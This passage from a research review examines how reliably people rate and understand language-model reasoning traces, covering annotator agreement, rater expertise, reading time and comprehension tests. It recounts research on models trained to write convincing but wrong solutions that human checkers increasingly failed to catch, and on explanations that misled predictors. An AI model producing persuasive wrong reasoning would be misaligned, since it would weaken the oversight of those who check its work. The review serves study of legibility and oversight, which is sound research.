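Annotators have reached high agreement on errors in short reasoning texts. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), three annotators separately checked 10 chains of legal reasoning. Pairwise kappa ranged from 0.783 to 0.862 and averaged 0.819. The annotators were students, not lawyers, and worked from 11 written guidelines. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three evaluators marked errors in the steps of puzzle solutions and agreed 89% to 93% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, and evaluators were told to mark an error whenever they were unsure,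 which settles many borderline cases in advance.

The largest set of judgments comes from mathematics. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. The judges marked 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. About 43% of all the proofs were correct, so this agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.80. The judges read finished proofs, which are tidier than raw traces.

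Dekoninck and colleagues also estimated how often a single judge was wrong. If each judge errs with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This gives a $p$ of about 5%. The true rate is probably higher, because the judges' errors are unlikely to be independent. The project's coordinator found that most disagreements came from mistakes that one judge had overlooked. When a mistake is subtle enough for one judge to miss, the other is more likely than usual to miss it too, in which case they agree on the wrong verdict.

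Graders agree less when they check a proof in more detail. *IMProofBench* (2025) had experts grade models' proofs on research-level problems. More than one person graded the work on 43 of the questions, giving 144 comparisons between graders on eight yes-or-no categories. The last column below shows the highest chance-corrected agreement possible at each percentage, assuming that chance agreement is calculated from the graders' pooled proportions. Under that assumption, chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is at least 50%.

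| Category | Raw agreement | Highest possible chance-corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the problem | 81.5% | 0.63 |
| Useful progress | 75.9% | 0.52 |
| Invented facts | 74.4% | 0.49 |
| Conceptual error | 74.0% | 0.48 |
| Calculation error | 70.4% | 0.41 |
| Mathematical insight | 68.9% | 0.38 |
| Incorrect logic | 66.7% | 0.33 |

"Mathematical insight" predictably ranks near the bottom in agreement, but "calculation error" is only slightly above it. A calculation is either right or wrong, so when graders disagree about one, some have probably missed a mistake that others found or labeled it differently.

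Long raw traces are also harder to judge because a model may make a mistake and correct it several paragraphs later, so annotators need a rule for whether the mistake still counts. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) keeps the work manageable by having annotators with graduate training judge one section of a trace at a time, for both usefulness and correctness. Automatic checks first select traces that probably contain an error. This saves a lot of expensive reading, but annotators who expect an error will search harder than someone reading an ordinary trace.

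### Whether checkable questions produce more agreement

These figures suggest that people agree more when they can check something than when they report an impression, but the comparison is rough because the studies differ in their raters, texts and agreement coefficients. Studies in which the same people answered both kinds of question allow a better comparison.

In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had seven radiology residents rate R1's and o1's answers to 27 written questions, but not the models' raw traces. The reliability of a single resident's score was 0.608 for factual accuracy and 0.216 for comprehensibility, the criterion closest to readability.

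Other studies of answers and explanations also found more agreement on correctness or completeness than on qualities such as clarity, difficulty and coherence. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Fleiss's kappa was 0.63 for the completeness of answers but 0.12 to 0.27 for structural clarity, relevance and keeping to the scope of the question. The physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had an average kappa of 0.61 on the correctness of answers and an alpha of 0.21 on the difficulty of questions. Two annotators in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reached an alpha of 0.42 on the correctness of written justifications and −0.04 on their coherence.

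Part of this gap comes from the ceiling problem. In the fact-checking study, 92% of the paired coherence scores were within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. The annotators hardly disagreed, but the texts varied too little for alpha to show it. The residents' comprehensibility scores were also bunched near the top, averaging 4.63 out of 5 for R1. Factual accuracy in that study was the average of three separate ratings (correctness, completeness and precision), and averaging removes some noise. Comparing comprehensibility with correctness alone would be fairer.

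The pattern also has exceptions. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, three senior orthopedic specialists rated the models' rationales for cases of low back pain. The intraclass correlations were 0.94 and 0.95 for "trust and satisfaction", a highly subjective measure, but 0.78 and 0.76 for "groundedness". The ceiling effect worked in the opposite direction here, since groundedness scores averaged almost 4.9 out of 5 with very little spread, while trust scores varied much more.

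A criterion's name is a poor guide to how far raters will agree on it. Relevance had some of the lowest agreement in the drug-discovery study. But when four experienced physicians rated summaries of patients' health data in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), relevance had the highest agreement of any criterion, with an intraclass correlation of 0.65. The lowest in that study, at −0.09, was for whether the clinical reasoning was justifiable. Agreement seems to depend on whether raters can check their judgment against something other than their own taste, such as a reference answer, a list of required points or a patient's record.

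Raters also agree more when the question covers only a small piece of text. Two reviewers in *BrainTRACE* (2026) scored 60 steps of models' reasoning about brain scans from 1 to 5. Their weighted kappa was between 0.65 and 0.94 for the first five stages and 0.31 for the last, in which the model combined the evidence. Each stage had only about ten steps, so these values are noisy. Still, rating the readability of a whole trace resembles that last stage, because the reader has to combine judgments of many uneven passages into one number. Asking "Could you follow this step?" throughout the trace would probably produce more agreement than asking once at the end, and would show where readers got lost.

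Errors can still be hard to find. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), in which three doctors rated models' reasoning, describes spotting invented facts as harder than judging overall quality or the experience of reading. Raters can still agree on a mistake that is hard to spot, if it is undeniable once someone points it out, and they can disagree completely about readability even when they find it very easy to rate.

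### Experts, students and crowdworkers

Before reasoning models existed, *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowdworkers with English teachers as judges of stories. The teachers' ratings distinguished human stories from a language model's, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not, even though the workers had met strict entry requirements. The crowdworkers did better when they saw a human story next to the model's.

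That is good evidence that expertise can help people tell good text from bad, but experts can still disagree. The four physicians who rated health summaries had almost 12 years of clinical experience on average, and their agreement ranged from 0.65 to slightly below zero depending on the question. Students with written guidelines reached 0.82 on legal errors. In Li and colleagues' pancreatic cancer study, the two surgeons who rated the final answers had a kappa of 0.813, compared with 0.624 for the two physicians who rated the reasoning. But the two pairs were given different texts, questions and amounts of information, so the gap may have nothing to do with their expertise.

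Direct comparisons of experience within one profession show little difference in ratings. Eminovic and colleagues found no significant difference between junior (second-year) and more senior residents when they combined both models' scores. Junior residents rated o1 slightly higher overall than senior residents did (3.81 against 3.63). The row labels in the table comparing the two groups seem to be in the wrong order, because the averages for each criterion match those for other criteria in the main results. No row has a significant difference, but with four junior and three senior raters, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Levy and colleagues also found no effect of expertise in their comprehension test, which a later section covers.

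Knowledge of the exact subject seems to matter more than seniority. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared two versions of simulated patient conversations across 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, called the versions "comparable" in 22 scenarios, most of them outside gastroenterology. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers kept only the other 19. Some of that rise is automatic, since leaving out one rater's undecided cases removes disagreements. But it is sensible for specialists not to choose when a case is outside their field, because forcing them to choose would add noise to the ratings.

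Language can also affect agreement. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) had 11 raters mark whether a text contained an unsupported claim. Fleiss's kappa for the Korean group was 0.018. The two raters who agreed most, with a kappa of 0.583, had both completed the English version, and the paper suggests that familiarity with the material explains most of the remaining agreement. This evidence is weak because the highest kappa among 55 possible pairs will be high partly by chance. The study does show that a yes-or-no format doesn't ensure agreement when raters are poorly placed to answer the question.

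### Readers who fill in the gaps

Subject knowledge has an awkward effect on readability ratings in particular. Suppose a model answers the earlier question about average speed with this trace:

> Equal distances, so take the harmonic mean: 2 × 60 × 30 / 90 = 40.

A mathematics teacher reading a trace that uses the harmonic mean will remember why it applies to equal distances and find the trace perfectly clear. Someone who has never met the term will see an unexplained formula. The teacher may not notice that a step is missing, because filling it in takes no effort. The teacher's high rating is honest, but it partly reflects what the teacher already knows.

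When graders disagreed in *IMProofBench*, the second grader had sometimes not known that a result cited by the model existed, so they treated it as an unsupported claim and marked the proof wrong. The main graders were experts on their own questions and were less likely to make that mistake.

Expertise can also lower a readability rating, because a specialist is more likely to notice a mistake and mark the trace down for it (the halo effect again). An expert panel and a lay panel could therefore give a trace the same average rating for opposite reasons.

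The right rater depends on who will use the trace. If a company shows traces to customers, its raters should resemble its customers. If engineers will read traces to investigate what an AI agent did, engineers who know the system should rate them, even if the general public couldn't follow them. For radiology training, residents were sensible judges of whether an answer was comprehensible but weaker judges of whether it was true. Eminovic and colleagues acknowledge that the residents may have missed subtle errors that a senior radiologist would catch, so it would make sense to have different people rate comprehensibility and accuracy.

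A single score won't work for all readers, so researchers could report results for each group separately, using a short test of subject knowledge to define the groups. The gastroenterologist's answers show that job titles are a poor substitute for such a test.

### Training, calibration and attention checks

Calibration means having raters score some of the same texts, compare their results and clarify the instructions before the main work. It can raise agreement. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.70 in the first round of annotation to 0.86 in the second. The paper attributes the improved agreement on relevance to detailed guidelines that standardized what counted as important.

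In a larger pilot by Dekoninck and colleagues, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, with two judges on roughly 35% of them. The team used the disagreements to revise the instructions, and the final version specified which omissions were acceptable in a correct proof. Judges could mark a verdict as uncertain, or abstain if they lacked the knowledge or found a proof too convoluted. A readability study should count the "too convoluted" abstentions instead of dropping them, because although they are a nuisance when collecting verdicts on correctness, they are evidence about readability.

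Agreement figures are only meaningful if raters work alone first, because agreement after discussion mostly reflects how well the raters negotiated. The two experts in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) each graded all 48 solutions before they discussed their differences and settled on a single grade for each. The clinicians in *Seeing Is Not Acting* followed the same order, and the paper calculates agreement from their original scores.

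Training doesn't always raise agreement. Hsu and colleagues gave annotators written guidelines and 20 annotated examples, but agreement stayed close to zero. Eminovic and colleagues supplied reference answers for all nine criteria, but a reference answer helps raters judge whether a statement is true much more than whether it is comprehensible.

Training can also lead raters to apply a rule about the text instead of reporting whether they could follow it. Applying a rule is fine for comparing models on a fixed standard. But to learn how ordinary users experience a trace, researchers should train raters to use the scale without telling them what to find readable.

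Attention checks are meant to catch raters who click through without reading. Researchers commonly tell raters to give a particular response in the middle of the task, or ask about something the text plainly contained. For reasoning traces, a researcher could insert a paragraph of nonsense into the middle of one trace and see whether its score falls. Questions about the content need more care, because an attentive rater may fail one if the trace is unreadable. Excluding that rater would misleadingly raise both the average score and the agreement. The safest check uses an easy text, and researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see the ratings.

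Repeating questions gives more information about raters than a single trap question does. Annotators in the drug-discovery study saw five questions twice and gave the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. They agreed with each other far less on structural clarity. This suggests that they held fairly stable but different views of what clear structure is, so more careful reading would not remove the disagreement.

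*Evaluating DeepResearch and DeepThink in anterior cruciate ligament surgery patient education* reports an intraclass correlation between two evaluators of 0.79 for clarity and 0.80 overall, but each evaluator's consistency with their own earlier scores was only 0.62 and 0.67. This is suspicious because people rarely agree with a colleague more than with themselves. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.85 for a criterion on which both models scored 4.0 out of 4 with no variation. A correlation can't be calculated from identical scores, so the published scores may date from after the evaluators had settled their differences.

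Researchers can also record how people read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow annotators as they chose between pairs of responses, and related their reading behavior to how far they agreed (overall alpha was 0.25). Similar records could help researchers distinguish a rater who gave a trace a low score after reading all of it from one who gave the same score after reading only the first paragraph.

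## The time it takes to read a long trace

Traces on hard problems often take most of an hour to read, and some would take an afternoon. A rater who scores a trace after reading only the first paragraph may be careless, or may have been put off by its length.

### How long traces are

Trace length depends heavily on the model and the task. In one experiment in *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate the arguments in reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than five times as much as gpt-oss-120b. Traces for competition mathematics in *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) are much longer. The longest are in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), for which Wang, Motwani and colleagues gave models 113 mathematics problems, most of them unsolved.

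| Task | Average tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment in *TRACE* | gpt-oss-120b 503; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,048; DeepSeek-R1 2,773 | *TRACE* |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad-style problems) | GPT-5 6,742; Qwen3-235B 16,849; Gemini 2.5 Pro 17,645 | *Formula-One Prompting* |
| AIME 2025 (a US school competition) | GPT-5 13,000; Gemini 3.0 Pro 15,000; DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 23,000 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
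| Codeforces (programming contests) | Gemini 3.0 Pro 22,000; GPT-5 29,000; DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 77,000 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Unsolved problems in the easiest of three groups | Gemini 3.1 Pro 24,300; DeepSeek V4 Pro 63,500; Claude Opus 4.6 81,900 | Wang and colleagues |

The last three rows count all the model's output, including the final answer. Raters could read only some of these traces, because the companies behind the closed models hide theirs. The three open models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged more than 50,000 tokens each at every level of difficulty.

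People's reasoning, at least when they say it aloud, is much shorter than a long trace. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved problems that needed no special knowledge. The median transcript had 326 words, and the middle half ranged from 167 to 525. Models' traces on the same 30 problems had a median of 475 words, so the models were only moderately wordier than people on easy problems. A 15,000-token trace has roughly 11,000 words, about 35 times as many as the median transcript. Part of that gap comes from the difficulty of the problems, and people also tend to leave familiar steps unsaid when they think aloud.

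### The cost of reading everything

The usual figure for reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently reading English nonfiction averaged 238 words per minute, and most read between 175 and 300.

Converting tokens to words takes another assumption. A common rule of thumb for English prose is 0.75 words per token, which gives 11,250 words for a 15,000-token trace:

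$$\frac{15{,}000 \times 0.75}{238} \approx 47 \text{ minutes}$$

Three raters who each read 200 such traces need about 470 hours in total. Ten raters, enough to raise a single-rater reliability of 0.3 to about 0.81, need about 1,580 hours, or almost four full working weeks each.

| Words per minute | Basis | One trace | Three raters, 200 traces | Ten raters, 200 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Fast end of the normal range | 38 min | 375 h | 1,250 h |
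| 238 | Average for nonfiction | 47 min | 473 h | 1,576 h |
| 175 | Slow end of the normal range | 64 min | 643 h | 2,143 h |
| 130 | Slowest error-spotting test | 87 min | 865 h | 2,885 h |

These totals leave out breaks, rereading and the time it takes to answer questions. The bottom row is probably the most accurate for anyone who tries to follow the reasoning. It comes from the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, which required students to find a word that didn't fit in each paragraph. Students read 154 words per minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The texts were harder than those in some similar tests but were still ordinary prose.

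Mathematics is slower to read because a short line can require a lot of work. "x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3)" takes a second or two to look at, but a reader who wants to check it has to multiply out the brackets. The rule for converting tokens to words also fails here, since a formula may contain many tokens and hardly any words. Code is also slow to read, because the reader must remember what each variable holds.

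When a model backtracks, the reader also has to decide which earlier results still stand. Wang and colleagues used keywords to count changes of strategy and found 3.41 per 1,000 tokens in Kimi K2.6's output on the hardest problems, where it averaged 64,100 tokens. That is nearly 220 changes in a trace of that length, or about one a minute at normal reading speed. The changes may be unevenly spread, since *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of 6,000 traces on competition mathematics, describes backtracking that comes in bursts. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors in traces struggled to connect premises with conclusions when a model corrected itself or branched off.

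Few annotation studies report time. In *TRAIL* (2025), annotators marked errors in records of AI agents at work. Each record took an average of 30 minutes for general research tasks and 40 for software repairs, and four rounds of verification brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The records often exceeded what a language model can take in at once, typically 100,000 tokens or more. Reading 100,000 tokens of prose would take over five hours, so the annotators presumably skipped much of the longest records. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours checking models' solutions step by step, including three rounds of review, though these were written solutions rather than raw traces.

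### How studies keep the reading short

Most studies with human readers keep reading time short by using very little text. Bhambri and colleagues showed each participant five raw traces, which totaled about 1,400 words, or six minutes of reading. Felder and colleagues used three traces in all.

Easy problems also help keep reading time down. A third of the problems that Li, Kargupta and colleagues wrote were story problems, a category that includes school questions about distance, speed and time. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's reasoning grew in proportion to problem size on tasks that needed reasoning. On simpler tasks, the models did not use more tokens as the problems got bigger.

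Researchers can also choose a model that writes less. Using gpt-oss-120b instead of R1 in the first experiment in *TRACE* would have removed about four-fifths of the text. Keeping only traces with correct answers may also reduce the amount to read. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten models and found that shorter traces for the same question were generally more likely to be correct.

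All of these choices are reasonable for a small study, but they make its results a poor guide to long traces. The R1 trace in the Bosse example had about 270 words, and a 15,000-token trace is more than 40 times as long. According to Marjanović and colleagues, R1 also tends to return repeatedly to ideas it has already examined, and it occasionally becomes incoherent when its reasoning gets very long. Raters who see only short traces can't report on either problem. A finding that people can follow a model's 300-word traces is therefore almost no evidence about whether they could follow a trace from the same model that takes an hour to read.

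### Tired and hurried raters

The psychologist Ronald Carver put skimming for ideas at about 450 words per minute and scanning for particular words at about 650. At those speeds, a 15,000-token trace takes 25 minutes to skim or 17 to scan. Brysbaert accepts that reading and scanning differ but doubts Carver's proposal that people have a separate speed for each purpose. In Carver's experiment, people understood less of 100-word passages when the passages appeared faster. According to a review by Keith Rayner and colleagues that Brysbaert cites, people can't exceed 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding.

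Long sessions don't always slow readers down. Miles Tinker had people read short, easy paragraphs for 30 minutes, and they averaged 317 words per minute, about the same as in tests lasting under two minutes. But the paragraphs were unrelated and only 30 words each, so a lapse of attention had little effect. A reader who drifts off for a minute in a proof, however, may not understand the next ten pages.

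It is less clear how much fatigue affects people who read AI output. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of models' responses and tested whether people noticed errors. Longer responses also took longer to read, so the study could not separate the effect of more information from the effects of time, fatigue or wandering attention. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* complained that traces were too long and repetitive, which made it hard to form an overall picture.

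Judging a trace by its opening is risky. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* usually started correctly and went wrong after a few steps. In one trace, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried and failed to find a formula for a knot's volume, wrote "I need to accept that I cannot find it", and then submitted a guess. A rater who stopped early would not learn that the answer was a guess. The tone of a trace may not give much warning either. Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that people's transcripts became less coherent when they got a problem wrong, while models' incorrect traces remained highly coherent.

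Some raters will give up on long traces. If they leave the question blank, the longest and most confusing traces will have the most missing scores, and the average readability score will be too high. Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated with missing scores, but that doesn't remove this bias.

Researchers can catch some hurried raters by recording time, though the limit has to suit the text. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had 800 paid workers each judge one short scenario with a model's reasoning, which took a median of 6.8 minutes, and excluded anyone who finished in under a minute. A one-minute limit would be useless for an 11,250-word trace. Even the same proportion of the expected time, about 15%, would accept someone who spent seven minutes on it, which works out at 1,600 words per minute. A limit of 11 minutes would exclude anyone reading faster than about 1,000 words per minute.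 (Levy and colleagues also recorded response times in their comprehension test, which the next section covers.)

### Ways to cut the cost

**Random excerpts** are the cheapest option. Suppose researchers divide an 11,250-word trace into 20 equal blocks and show raters three of them, which takes about seven minutes. Over many traces, this gives a fair estimate of how readable a typical passage is. But if one block is gibberish, the raters have only a 15% chance of seeing it. They are even less likely to notice a contradiction between two blocks, because both have to be in the sample:

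$$\frac{3}{20} \times \frac{2}{19} \approx 1.6\%$$

Even with 14 of the 20 blocks, raters would miss the contradiction slightly more than half the time. An excerpt can also seem less readable than it is, for example if the model defined a symbol 3,000 words earlier. Supplying some of the surrounding text helps. When Feng and colleagues had a language model label passages as making progress or reviewing earlier work, they gave it the five passages before and after each one, and its labels matched human labels 90% of the time.

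**Splitting a trace into segments** and sharing them among raters covers the whole text without anyone having to read for 47 minutes, although the total reading time stays the same. *The Shape of Overthinking* treats every nonempty line as a segment, which is easy to automate but could leave a rater with only a formula. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, describe a tool that arranges an agent's run into nested steps, so annotators can see where each step belongs. The main drawback of splitting is that no rater reads the whole trace, so raters could find every segment clear even when the argument connecting them makes no sense.

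Raters who read a whole run can still disagree. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for the step that caused an AI agent to fail. Two students who examined the same run chose the same step 40.3% of the time and were within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

Summaries help readers find their way around a long trace. The students in *LongRCA Bench* had factual summaries written by a model, but they had to support their answers with evidence from the original record. Raters in a readability study should likewise score only the original text, because summaries tend to leave out failed attempts, which may have affected the answer. Feng and colleagues found that removing failed branches from incorrect traces substantially improved accuracy, which suggests that abandoned ideas continue to influence the model's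 later reasoning.

**Structured displays** keep the original text but add an overview of its structure. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* wanted highlights for assumptions and turning points. Some read the initial plan most closely, while others concentrated on key results or signs of repetition. Highlighting would direct them all to the same passages, which could raise agreement without making the trace easier to follow. The overview can also be wrong. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram, and the code for every diagram ran without errors, but a diagram can still misrepresent the reasoning. Felder and colleagues recorded how long people spent with their displays, and a later section covers the results.

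A model judge can read every trace and leave people to check a selection. If people check only the traces it flags, they won't find what it missed, including text that is hard only for human readers. They therefore also need to read a random sample of the traces that passed, and more than one person needs to do the checking. *CrossTrace* (2026) reports that, after automatic checks, the first author reviewed 150 records and found no fabricated steps among 678, but it cautions that this is a single annotator's assessment.

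Two models that labeled the same traces in *Annotrace* agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82, but this doesn't show that people would agree with either model, so human checks are still needed. A model judge could help raters find contradictions between distant parts of a trace by searching the whole trace and showing them, side by side, two passages that may conflict. Raters would then only have to check those passages, but they would miss any contradictions the model didn't find.

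### A sampling plan for 200 traces

A combination of these methods makes more sense than any one of them. For 200 traces of about 15,000 tokens each, a workable plan would be:

| Stage | What happens | Human reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A model judge scores all 200 traces | None |
| Excerpts | From each trace, raters see three random 400-word excerpts, each with 100 words of context. Three people read each excerpt, from a group of 15 | 63 h |
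| Full reading | Ten other people each read 20 traces chosen at random and the 10 remaining traces that the judge scored lowest | 236 h |

The total reading time is about 300 hours at 238 words per minute, less than a fifth of the time ten people would need to read everything. At 130 words per minute, it is about 550 hours. Each rater in the excerpt group should see at most one excerpt from any trace, so that having read another part of the trace doesn't affect the score.

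Researchers already measure agreement on part of a collection. In *CodeTracer* (2026), the authors annotated agents' runs and a second person independently labeled a random 15% of them. Agreement on the step where a run went wrong had a kappa of 0.73. Here, the main agreement figure should come from the 20 random traces. The 10 low-scoring traces need a separate figure because they were chosen to show how people handle difficult text and don't represent the whole collection.

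Raters who read the full traces would need about 24 hours each, so they should read no more than two traces a day. Each rater should get a different random order, so that the same traces aren't always read when raters are most tired. Researchers should record the time spent on each page and set the 11-minute limit before seeing any scores. Raters should be free to stop early if they mark where and why, and researchers should report the share who did.

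Researchers can also use the 20 random traces to test the excerpt scores. If the average excerpt scores for these traces closely match the scores from people who read them in full, the excerpt scores for the other traces are probably a decent guide to whole-trace readability. With only 20 traces, though, the estimate would be imprecise, since a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.92. If the correlation is weak, the researchers should report the excerpt scores only as the readability of individual passages.

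Full readers should also mark any two distant passages that contradict each other. If they find none in the 20 random traces, up to 14% of all such traces could still contain a contradiction that readers would notice, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would require finding no contradictions in 59 random traces, or about 465 hours of reading with ten raters.

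## Tests of what readers understand from a trace

Someone who spends 47 minutes reading a long trace and then rates it has only reported how readable it seemed. A comprehension test gives the reader a task with a checkable answer instead. Researchers have tried three such tasks:

| Task | Where the correct answer comes from | How someone could succeed without following the text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution is correct | A known solution to the problem | Solve the problem independently |
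| Predict how the model will answer a new question | The model's actual answer | Assume that the model will be right |
| Name the earlier step that influenced a later one | An experiment in which researchers delete steps and let the model continue | Work backwards from hints in the question |

Because of the shortcuts in the last column, a score should be compared with a baseline. If 80% of the solutions in a test are correct, a reader who accepts them all without reading scores 80%. Ideally, researchers also give people the same task without the trace and measure how much the trace adds to their scores.

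### Judging whether a solution is correct

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) define legible reasoning as reasoning that is clear and easy to check. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers, and had 75 paid contractors check its solutions at different points in training. The contractors had 45 seconds to mark each solution "True" or "False", without a calculator or scratch paper, and had to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer.

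The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and left out four contractors who did no better than chance. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so a contractor who accepted every solution would have been right half the time. No contractor worked for more than four hours or learned which judgments were right, which limited the effects of fatigue and practice.

Before the model was trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, contractors could reliably tell its correct solutions from incorrect ones. Afterwards, they were noticeably slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. During training, the model began to solve each question in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still correct. This is much better evidence that such training can harm readability than DeepSeek's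 remark about R1-Zero, because it comes from a controlled comparison with human readers.

Some of the decline may be due to the length of the solutions, though. At 238 words per minute, a person can read about 180 words in 45 seconds, so contractors would have had to judge any longer solution before finishing it. The texts were also worked solutions to school problems, not the raw traces of today's reasoning models.

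Kirchner and colleagues then tried rewarding the model for correct solutions that a much smaller model found convincing. Contractors became faster and more accurate at checking these solutions over successive rounds of training. By the end, the model's solutions were as easy to check as the ones it wrote before any training, and more of them were correct. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that the researchers call a "legibility tax".

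The same training taught the model to write convincing wrong solutions on request. In one example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, wrongly gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each person owes $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person owes $75. In a pilot study, contractors got worse at judging such solutions in later rounds. The study had only 10 contractors, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month.

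*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a later study of this kind, measures how often people correctly judge whether a model's answer is right, and how often their feedback leads the model to fix a wrong one. The researchers excluded 36 participants who had copied text from the task at least twice, since they might have been pasting it into other tools. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* said they checked steps with a web search or against their own knowledge. In a test, this means the score partly reflects information from outside the trace, though such checking is sensible in ordinary use.

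*Critical or Compliant?* asked people to look for errors that researchers had planted in chains of reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest to detect, and the paper suggests that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. Participants who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. The format of the trace may also affect error detection. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), simple traces worked better than more structured ones.

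### Predicting what the model will do

If an explanation shows how a model reached an answer, it should help a reader predict the model's other answers. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model explains that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

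Hase and Bansal ran careful tests of this kind in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), before reasoning models existed. Their models were small classifiers that labeled movie reviews as positive or negative, or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations used methods such as listing influential words or showing similar cases, and contained no step-by-step reasoning. In 39 test sessions, 32 undergraduates gave 2,166 responses.

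In one version, participants studied 16 examples of a model's behavior and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the other, they saw a case and the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model had been wrong on half of the original cases, so participants couldn't succeed just by working out the true answer.

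Explanations helped very little. Without them, participants were right about 70% of the time on new cases and 63% on edited ones. Only 2 of the 20 comparisons in the main results showed a statistically significant improvement, of about 10 and 11 percentage points, and about one would be expected by chance.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings didn't predict whether participants got the edited case right. For movie reviews, accuracy changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points when the rating rose from 4 to 5, and the range for the income data was almost the same. Hase and Bansal point out that there could still be a relationship. A gain of 5 points for each step on the scale would be quite useful, and it is consistent with their data.

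Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with GPT-4. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. With an explanation (either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written afterwards), average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct answers in 700 predictions, which could easily be due to chance.

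The paper concludes that explanations help users anticipate the model's behavior, but the human results only weakly support this. Volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

Some researchers now use a language model as the predictor, as in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tried five predictor models and found that adding ordinary explanations from the two models under study to the transcript did not improve predictions. Training those models to explain themselves better helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

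These results may not carry over to people. The model judge in Hong and Roth's study matched the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations also helped it much more than they helped the volunteers.

### Naming the step that influenced a later one

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked whether readers can tell which sentence in a trace led to a later one. They collected 30 traces, one from DeepSeek-R1 and one from Qwen3-32B for each of 15 grade-school mathematics problems. Eighty people answered 50 questions with four options each.

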